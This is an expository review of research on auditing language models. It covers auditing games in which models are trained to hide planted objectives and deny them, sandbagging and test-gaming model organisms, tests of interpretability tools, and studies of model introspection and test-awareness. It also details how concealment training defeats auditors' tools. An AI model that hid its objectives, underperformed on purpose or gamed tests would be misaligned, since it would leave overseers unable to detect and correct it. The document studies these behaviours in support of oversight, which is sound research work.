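Researchers who test predictions about brackets or prices already know which behaviour they want to predict, but an auditor of a commercial model may not know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is wrong. Auditing games imitate this situation by having one team train a hidden objective or habit into a model, which another team has to find without knowing what it is.

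### How a game works

The first team plants a behaviour by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of specialised examples. Researchers call the result a model organism, after biologists' laboratory animals. The team usually also trains the model to deny the behaviour when asked about it. The auditors study the model within a fixed limit on time or queries. They then describe what they think the first team planted, and a judge who knows the answer marks the description.

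Researchers measure a tool's uplift by running the audit with and without it. Otherwise, auditors who have a tool that reads activations may credit it with a finding that questioning the model alone would have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

Audits of ordinary models are hard to check. If an auditor reports that a commercial model secretly favours one country and the developer disagrees, there may be no way to settle the matter. If the auditor finds nothing, either the model is harmless or the auditor's tools are too weak. When researchers plant the behaviour themselves, they know what it is, so they can measure how often the model shows it and how often auditors miss it. They can also count false alarms by including harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained some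 of five models to underperform on purpose. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two once they could also train the models.

### The 2025 game and its successors

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of game in 2025. They trained a model to conceal its objective, which was to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. Sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the teams' success to inspecting active features.

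This was good evidence that people can find an objective a model has learned to hide, but much weaker evidence of how often they would succeed. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 99% for the true success rate, and all four teams examined the same model. The teams' success rate also does not show how much the autoencoders added to the other techniques.

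Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. Other researchers therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which at first audited the same model. An agent can start afresh any number of times, so researchers can measure how much a tool helps over hundreds of attempts.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 such targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, which they told to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each target has one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety.

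They planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to hide it, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained them to imitate example answers that revealed nothing. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalised answers that disclosed the behaviour, and made the models less likely to disclose it. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods produced 56 models.

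The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It made 16 attempts per target with each tool, and it could also chat with the target in every attempt. In each attempt, the agent investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
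| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, used by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Prefilling means writing the first words of the target's reply and letting the target continue. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues a text outside the chat format. None of the three requires reading activations. They helped only when another AI model wrote many varied prompts and the tool returned all the results.

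Honesty steering, which adds a direction for honesty to the target's activations, made the agent less successful than chat alone. The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would predict. The average uplift from all five depended on how the target had been trained:

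| How the target learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average uplift from white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | Close to zero |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

These averages hide some successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In a version trained with documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting. With sparse autoencoders it found it in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, though, and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. No white-box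 tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but user sampling did, because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

### When a tool finds evidence and the agent misses it

A tool can find the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One model wrote programs that just returned the answers the tests expected, and presented them as complete solutions. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue. The agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for this behaviour.

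Agents also neglected useful tools, never using text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. Other tools distracted them. Models under honesty steering often confessed to misconduct they hadn't committed, and the agents spent their budget on these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

Low scores can also reflect a poor implementation of a tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) rebuilt honesty steering with new data and a different way of applying the direction. On the models trained with documents, the new version found 83–91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 35–39% for the original tool and 42–44% without steering. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead added small sets of weights that make a model describe behaviours it has learned. With these,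 the agent did substantially better than with any earlier white-box or black-box tool in the benchmark. So the 2026 ranking in *AuditBench* compared particular implementations of the tools, and it changed within months.

The scoring is lenient for all of them. The agent gets ten guesses, and every target contains a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. But the targets keep Llama's own quirks, so a guess marked wrong might describe a real behaviour.

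### Secrets that models keep

Black-box methods had already done better in a simpler game. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use information while denying they had it. Some played Taboo, each with a secret word, and Karvonen and colleagues later used these models to test activation oracles. Others followed an instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, a code that makes text look like random characters. A third group answered as though they knew whether the user was a man or a woman.

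The auditor here was a smaller language model that had to guess the secret from an exchange with the target and the output of one tool. It was told what kind of secret to look for, and it didn't investigate anything by itself.

On ordinary requests, words and features extracted from the activations helped in most cases. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues extracted the same kinds of information from the models before fine-tuning. This didn't help, except slightly with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly read, so the useful signal must have come mostly from what the models learned in fine-tuning.

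When prompts asked directly about the secret, black-box methods did clearly better than white-box ones. Prefilling and user sampling let the auditor guess the user's gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box tools also beat the baseline on both, but by less. Nearly every method failed to reveal the Taboo word, probably because a model can refuse to answer without representing the word in its activations. An auditor who reads activations therefore still has to find prompts that make the model use the hidden information. Activation oracles later reached 21% on a Taboo test where, as Karvonen and colleagues report, the best earlier interpretability method scored 4%.

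White-box tools looked far better on Taboo in an earlier draft of the paper, for which Cywiński and colleagues had trained the models only on conversations about the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret even in unrelated contexts. When they added ten unrelated conversations for every relevant one, most of the tools' apparent success disappeared.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

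Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the problem was widespread. They collected 33 model organisms of four types and ran each one, along with the model it came from, on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

d_j = average of (h_j,fine-tuned − h_j,original)

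where h_j is the activation at token j in the middle layer. If fine-tuning had affected the model only on relevant inputs, this average should reveal little. Yet when they converted it into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the fine-tuning data, depending on the model. They also added the difference to the activations while the model was writing. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it promoted high-growth stocks.

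An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. With the results but no questions, it identified the aim for 82%. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions. The bar was fairly low, as naming the general topic could count, but the difference was also large under stricter grading, at 30% with the results and 1% without.

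Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, since a model trained only on examples about baking can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction d_j with the original model's. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, while predictions of unrelated text improved in two of them. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no such trace. A tool that succeeds in an auditing game may therefore be detecting the effects of narrow training, and a real model's faults may not come from narrow training.

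Black-box tools may benefit from the same narrowness. In *AuditBench*, text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents. Sheshadri and colleagues note that text completion matches the format of that training.

### The same habit, trained seven ways

Some models may be easier to read simply because they show the behaviour more often, so Szablewski and colleagues controlled for frequency. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits in small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training until the versions of each habit appeared about equally often on relevant prompts, in most cases within six percentage points.

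How easily tools could detect the habit still varied widely. The ranking of training methods by ease of detection changed from one habit to another, and often from one tool or base model to another. Rewriting the training data also made a difference, even with the same habit and method, but shuffling the data made very little. A tool's success on one model with a planted habit is therefore a poor guide to its success on another model with the same habit, let alone on a model with a fault nobody planted.

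Their strongest results also depended on comparing the target with a reference model, as Minder and colleagues had done. An outsider usually can't do that with a commercial model, and Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference model.

Models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training, for example on bad medical advice, may also be poor stand-ins for a model that coherently pursues a hidden goal, because they may not hold a stable position. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that such models contradict themselves when they answer the same question repeatedly, while frontier models score highly for consistency.

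### More realistic training

Researchers who defend the method accept much of this criticism. Zhong and colleagues argue that planted models give researchers more control but are less realistic, and that failures on them are still informative because a tool that does poorly in an easy, simplified setting is unlikely to work in a real audit. This is a good argument for taking failures more seriously than successes, provided that the planted setting is easier.

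In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the models from *Pando* and found that fine-tuning had damaged them. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their reasoning had become easy to distinguish from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained them to follow the same hidden rules using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The models recovered much of what they had lost, and the logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some failures of interpretability tools may come from damage to the models.

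A second safeguard is to plant behaviours in a way that resembles how real models acquire them. Szablewski and colleagues used an open model whose developers had published all of its training data, and added the behaviour during the original DPO stage. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to read. Distillation needs fewer resources. It trains a different base model to imitate the outputs of a model that already has the behaviour. Activation oracles revealed the behaviour 16.3% of the time in the imitators, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. This may be because the imitator is trained on a model's ordinary writing and not on the unnatural text used to plant the behaviour.

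Wang and colleagues instead move a fine-tuned model part of the way back to the original by averaging their weights:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_fine-tuned

With q = 1 the model is unchanged, and with q = 0 the planted behaviour is gone. They tried this on models with medical biases, such as one that recommends more aggressive treatment for young patients. At q = 0.8 the bias appeared as often as before, and it became too weak for their purposes only at 0.6 or below. Fine-tuning had reduced the model's medical accuracy to 82% of the original's, and lowering q restored it to as much as 97%.

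Researchers disagree about the simplest remedy, mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much as possible, since even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly weakened the traces, though one model then learned the planted facts less well. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles to compare models with and without mixing in eight cases. Mixing made the habit harder to detect in two cases, easier in two, and made no difference in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so. Their medical models had no readable traces to remove, and adding chat data changed how the models reasoned. Bulleted lists appeared in 11.1% of the reasoning, up from 1.5% in the original. It is probably sensible to check for traces first and mix in data only if they appear.

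More realistic models can be easier or harder to audit. Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models and found that those with a racial bias revealed more of it when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat quality. White-box tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering made audits of the age bias worse. Even the more realistic models have faults that someone chose and trained in, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether uplift on such models carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

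### What a win shows

An auditor could win every game of this kind by finding the planted behaviours, without learning how the model makes decisions. In *AuditBench*, for example, an agent wins by reporting that the model is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent doesn't have to explain how the model recognises a question about AI regulation, or predict what the model will do with a privacy bill that mentions AI in one clause.

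*Pando* comes closer to the problem because it scores auditors by their predictions of new decisions. Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from descriptions with ten fields. Each model follows a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. An AI agent sees ten of a model's decisions and one tool's output on the same cases, then writes down the rule it infers. Another model applies that rule to 90 new cases.

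The researchers also controlled what the models said about themselves. Some learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and the rest learned no explanation. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were false or missing, tools based on gradients, which measure how strongly each field affects the decision, improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Their outputs mostly reflected which fields and values were in the description, whether or not the decision depended on them.

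Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's decision on a new case X, D the ten known decisions, V the model's explanation and W the tool's output. Then

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The conditional mutual information I measures how much someone who already knows D, V and X can learn about Y from W. If the explanation contains the whole rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool adds nothing. A useless explanation may leave room for improvement, but only a tool whose output is relevant to the decision can provide it.

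Good predictions in *Pando* don't show that the auditor has recovered the procedure. A roughly correct rule can predict most cases, and Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store the rule as a tree. An auditor who names the right fields can still be wrong about many decisions, because a tree that uses four fields has 15 branching points and each may have its own threshold.

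## Tests and readings of behaviours that arose on their own

Nobody deliberately put the faults in an ordinary model, so there is no list of them to check an audit against. In *Would this change your answer?*, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues from Anthropic and its fellows programme check explanations by experiment instead. To test a claim that a phrase in the prompt caused a strange reply, they remove the phrase, run the model again and see whether the strange reply goes away. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), does this automatically for thousands of behaviours that nobody planted. They then use the results to test whether tools that read activations help an observer predict what an edit will do.

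### From a strange reply to a testable claim

For its main tests, CHIVE collected 30 replies from a model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies and flagged behaviour that seemed unexpected and occurred in at least 30% of them. It also wrote a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single reply. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that question for every later reply, which made the rates before and after an edit comparable.

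A user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. One function in the script, randomNum(max, min), multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds the result down and adds min. Given 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. An agent based on Opus 4.6 then looked for the cause by editing the prompt and collecting 30 new replies after each edit. When it renamed the parameters to a and b without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 replies.

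Its other edits show how much the names mattered:

| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Request to find bugs in the function | 43% |
| Comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

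The agent concluded that Gemma relies too heavily on names that suggest the ends of a range. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support each explanation, and CHIVE discards those with low scores. The researchers don't treat the remaining explanations as ground truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong, and they score predictions only against the measured effects of the edits.

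To do this, they write claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Renaming the parameters a and b changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true. Adding the comment changed it by about 14 points, so that claim would be false. The change from the request to find bugs fell between the two thresholds, so that edit would yield no claim. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each concerns a cause that the agent chose to test.

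The researchers also removed claims that had vague causes, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or described effects that a second agent couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B.

### No gain from reading activations

To test the tools, the researchers gave an AI agent the conversation and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline condition, the agent saw nothing else. In the other conditions, it could make up to five calls to one of three tools, all of which had helped auditors in earlier games with planted behaviours. It could ask an activation oracle questions about any passage, have a natural-language autoencoder describe the activations at up to 32 tokens per call, or get a list of the 15 most active sparse-autoencoder features at each of up to 32 tokens.

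The researchers used three different models as the predictor. Their AUC-ROC scores on the claims about Gemma were as follows:

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

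No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's considerably worse. The tools didn't help Opus 4.8 with the claims about Qwen3-8B either. Changing the number of calls or tokens made no significant difference. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. Putting back the claims they had filtered out didn't change the result.

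The accuracy figures show a shift that is not visible in the AUC-ROC scores. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. These figures imply an overall accuracy of about 73.5% without the tool and 71.5% with it. When the tool changed the agent's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit would have no effect. This bias would lead an auditor looking for causes to miss more of the real ones.

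The agent did take the tools' output into account, and this helped in individual cases. For example, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The agent had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its answer if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. After reading only the conversation, the agent estimated 50%. It lowered this to 25% because nothing in the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was distinguishing models that can generate text from those that can't. The edit had no effect, so the lower estimate was more accurate.

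In another case, the autoencoder misled the agent. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated tool, and changing the default eliminated the behaviour. When the agent had only the conversation, it noticed the default and leaned towards the right answer. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned giving examples of famous streamers. After reading them, the agent decided that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that changing the default wouldn't change the behaviour.

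### Causes and effects without the link

The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour, but they hardly ever stated that one caused the other. A judge checked 479 claims in which the edit did change Gemma's behaviour and found the causal link stated explicitly in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three (0.6%). Checking the descriptions of every token in the conversation raised the figure only to 1.2%, so the agent's choice of tokens was not the main problem.

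Weaker clues were more common. A judge who didn't know which claims were true found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. The clues contained some information, but the agent could have got most of it by reading the conversation. Adding the clues to the agent's predictions raised AUC-ROC by just 0.001.

This suggests why the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games, where a planted behaviour often leaves traces that nothing in the conversation explains, such as the secret word in Taboo. The causes of Gemma's mistakes were mostly in the prompt, where the agent could already read them. The agent had to identify which of the many things in the prompt had produced the mistake, and a list of active concepts doesn't show that.

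The researchers offer several possible explanations. The causal link may not be recoverable from activations alone, in which case auditors would need methods that examine weights or circuits. Or it may be there but current tools fail to extract it, and training them on CHIVE's data might help. The agents might also need better instructions. Attribution graphs seem a natural candidate for a follow-up, since they estimate how much one feature contributes to another, but CHIVE tested only tools that read activations. (Circuit tracing gave no reliable uplift in *Pando*, which is a reason for caution.)

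Another limitation is that the predictors could not edit the prompt or change activations. Editing the prompt would have meant running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict, and changing activations would have come close to that. The test therefore excludes patching and steering, which produced much of the best evidence about circuits. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

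The most important limitation is that anyone who can query the model can settle each of these claims by running the edited prompt. Karvonen's team concede that doing well on their test would have no direct use. They defend it as a proxy for questions that no experiment can settle, because a tool that fails where the answers are known deserves less trust where they aren't. This is reasonable if the two kinds of question are similar, but they may not be. A tool that can't tell which word in a prompt misled Gemma might still detect a suspicion that appears nowhere in the text.

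### Whether a model knows itself better than outsiders can

A model's explanation of its own choices can be as unreliable as a tool's explanation of them. In another CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 replies, and in its written reasoning it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigating agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 replies.

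Models may be able to learn to do better, especially if they have privileged access, meaning information about their own internal state that outside observers lack. To test for privileged access, researchers train two models on the same facts about one of them. Suppose Llama and GPT-4o both learn from thousands of records of Llama's behaviour. If Llama then predicts its own behaviour on new questions better than GPT-4o does, it may be using information that wasn't in the records.

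Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they would give but had not written down. For example, a model might be asked for the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The researchers did this with GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which doesn't show customers the weights.

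In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that trained the bracket networks, trained models to answer three harder kinds of question. The models had to describe the text that activates a feature, predict the result of activation patching, and say how an answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "The answer is B". Karvonen's team used CHIVE's claims instead, with the same two models as in the hint experiment.

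The main comparisons came out as follows:

| Study and prediction | Target model | Accuracy of the target | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues: a property of a short answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Binder and colleagues: a property of a short answer | GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Binder and colleagues: whether pressure such as "Are you sure?" changes the answer | Llama 3.1 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |
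| Li, Guo and colleagues: the answer without a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Li, Guo and colleagues: the answer without a hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% (Qwen3-8B) |
| *Would this change your answer?*: whether an edit changes a behaviour | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | No advantage | No disadvantage |

Later papers cite Binder and colleagues as evidence both for and against privileged access because they refer to different experiments. The models had a clear advantage in predicting simple properties of their own short answers, but none in predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence them.

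A further experiment strengthens the positive result. The researchers had trained a version of GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour. They then changed that behaviour by training the model on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Its predictions had therefore partly adjusted to changes that its training in self-prediction didn't cover.

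The ability is narrow, however. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of their reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model works out its answer internally and then reports the property it was asked about, which would be possible only for short answers. They acknowledge that the tasks models succeeded at have no practical use, since anyone could run the model instead.

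The same mechanism might explain why Qwen3-8B did so well on the hint questions in Li, Guo and colleagues' experiments. To say how its answer would change, the model needs its answer without the hint, which it can work out from the question. Working out an answer doesn't help it identify why it misread the range of a function. This explanation is speculative, and Binder and colleagues' own test with hints counts against it, because working out the answer internally should have helped there too. Karvonen's team propose two other explanations. Privileged access may be fragile, or CHIVE's behaviours may be so varied that both models were still learning the target's general tendencies and hadn't reached the point where privileged access would help.

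Researchers also dispute what an advantage would prove. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that a model may predict itself better than another model can, without any introspection, because the two differ in their training data or in what they learn easily. Testing each model on the other, as in the table, rules out that one is simply the better predictor, but not that models find behaviour like their own easier to learn.

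The feature-description results from Li, Guo and colleagues fit this objection quite well. They scored descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's features from 0 to 100 for agreement with existing labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own features, but its close predecessor Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, which is not significantly different. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. In general, models gave better descriptions the more closely their activations resembled the target's. Similar models therefore share the advantage, and calling it self-knowledge seems an overstatement.

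The lack of privileged access in CHIVE helps outsiders. After training on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B judged new claims about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversations. If a different model can learn equally well from the same data, an auditor who can't train a commercial model could train an open one to predict it. Collecting the data requires only queries to the target. The 28,330 investigations behind Qwen3-8B's training data cost about $26,000 in fees for the Claude models. Many auditors could afford that, but they would also have to pay to query a commercial target.

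Such a predictor would still need careful calibration. The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, on claims from its own investigations. It ranked new claims well, but it rarely reported that something had influenced it. When a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a moral question, the trained model identified the influence in only 11% of cases, up from 0% before training.

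### Explanations in the model's own words

Predicting the effect of an edit is a narrow skill. An explanation is more useful to an auditor if it helps predict the model's decisions on many new inputs, including ones the auditor wouldn't have thought to ask about. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models' ordinary explanations of their answers do this without special training.

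They gave 18 models short descriptions based on seven public datasets. A model might have to judge whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee is about to leave, or whom a self-driving car should hit. The model gave an answer and an explanation. A second model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first would say about a similar case that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers computed

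NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the predictor's accuracy and NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has corrected 6 of every 20 errors, for an NSG of 30%.

Averaged over five predictors, explanations from each of the 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Model size mattered among small models but made no clear difference among the leading commercial ones. Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. They take this as evidence of privileged access, but their test is weaker than Binder and colleagues', in which the other model first learns from thousands of the target's decisions.

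Some explanations were worse than none, leading all five predictors to the wrong answer in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car drive on, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking action. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. An auditor who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly, because the victims' sex seems to have been what mattered.

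CHIVE's results are less encouraging. Karvonen's team gave five predictor models of varying strength a conversation, with or without the target model's explanation of its strange behaviour, and asked them to judge the usual claims. The explanations didn't help. The team then trained the targets to write explanations like those from the investigations, including proposed experiments. These helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

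The two results probably differ because the tasks differ, as Karvonen's team suggest. A patient's record contains a handful of features, so a reader who knows which two mattered can tell a lot about how the model will decide similar cases. CHIVE's conversations are often long, and it selects behaviour that seems odd. A model that approves or rejects invoices from a standard form is more like the one judging patient records. Its explanations may well help an auditor predict its routine decisions, but they are likely to be least reliable when it does something unexpected.

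*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such explanations, argues that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as conclusive evidence of faithfulness, because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Mayne and colleagues collected one answer per input, so chance could account for some of the apparent contradictions. CHIVE avoids this problem with 30 replies per prompt. The position paper also says these explanations probably don't come from real introspection. An auditor can still use them if they improve predictions.

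### Developers' readings of their own models

A developer's claims about what its model represented but never wrote down are the hardest to check, because nobody knows the true answers. Karvonen's team give examples from Anthropic's system cards (the reports that accompany new models) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for unspoken awareness of being tested, reasoning about how a grader would score the answer, and unexpressed negative emotions. Karvonen's team note that Anthropic hedges most of the examples, since it is hard to know how far to trust the tools.

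One defence of these readings is that they only generate hypotheses for other methods to check. Karvonen's team tested this defence on four case studies from the paper that introduced natural-language autoencoders, including the one with the rigged calculator. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained before the paper appeared, for five possible explanations. In at least 60% of attempts on every case, the cause the autoencoder had revealed was among the first three guesses. Both models guessed the calculator's cause first every time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier, but the exercise suggests that plausible causes for a known behaviour are easy to think of. It is harder to tell which one is right, and the tools did not help with that.

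An auditor checking whether a model was aware of being tested has a hypothesis from the start, and first needs to establish whether the model represented the situation as a test at all. CHIVE's negative result has little bearing on this, because a suspicion that appears nowhere in the conversation is more like a secret word in Taboo than a misleading parameter name. Reading activations may work reasonably well here, provided the tool doesn't invent such suspicions.

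An activation explainer that invents mentions of being tested can greatly inflate estimates of how often a model suspects a test. Suppose a developer runs one on 1,000 test conversations and finds such mentions in 100 of them. If the explainer catches every real case and never wrongly reports one, the model suspected a test in 10% of the conversations. If it catches every real case but also reports suspicion in 8% of the conversations where there was none, the real figure is only about 2%. Running the explainer on ordinary conversations would give a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, because tests often look different from ordinary conversations.

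Even an accurate reading doesn't show that the suspicion affected what the model did, since a model might recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. Karvonen's team see their negative result as relevant to this second problem, because an auditor again needs to connect something in the activations to a behaviour. Developers can suppress the representation and see what changes, which the predictors in CHIVE could not do. When Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour rose, which is better evidence of influence than any description in words. To separate the effect of test-awareness from general damage to the model, researchers can subtract unrelated directions of the same size and check whether misbehaviour rises as much. An outsider reading a system card would need the results of such controls and the explainer's false-alarm rate to judge what a reported percentage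 means for the model's behaviour outside tests.

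## Whether a reading holds for other analysts, other inputs and later versions

A reading that has passed such controls still comes from one analysis of one version of a model. Anyone who relies on it assumes that another competent analyst would reach the same conclusion, and that it will still hold for new inputs and after the developer's next update. Researchers have tested these assumptions, mostly on small open models, and some kinds of reading hold up much better than others.

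### Two analysts and one model

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in them. A provider could use a circuit to describe that logic, but the description would be of little use to a regulator if a second analyst using the same tool on the same system would have produced a contradictory one.

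In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often this would happen. He ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, an early language model, for the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears in it only once. He took every setting from published code, including how to score the connections between components, what to substitute for a disabled connection, and how to measure whether the remaining circuit still does the task. He tried 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit that met his preset threshold.

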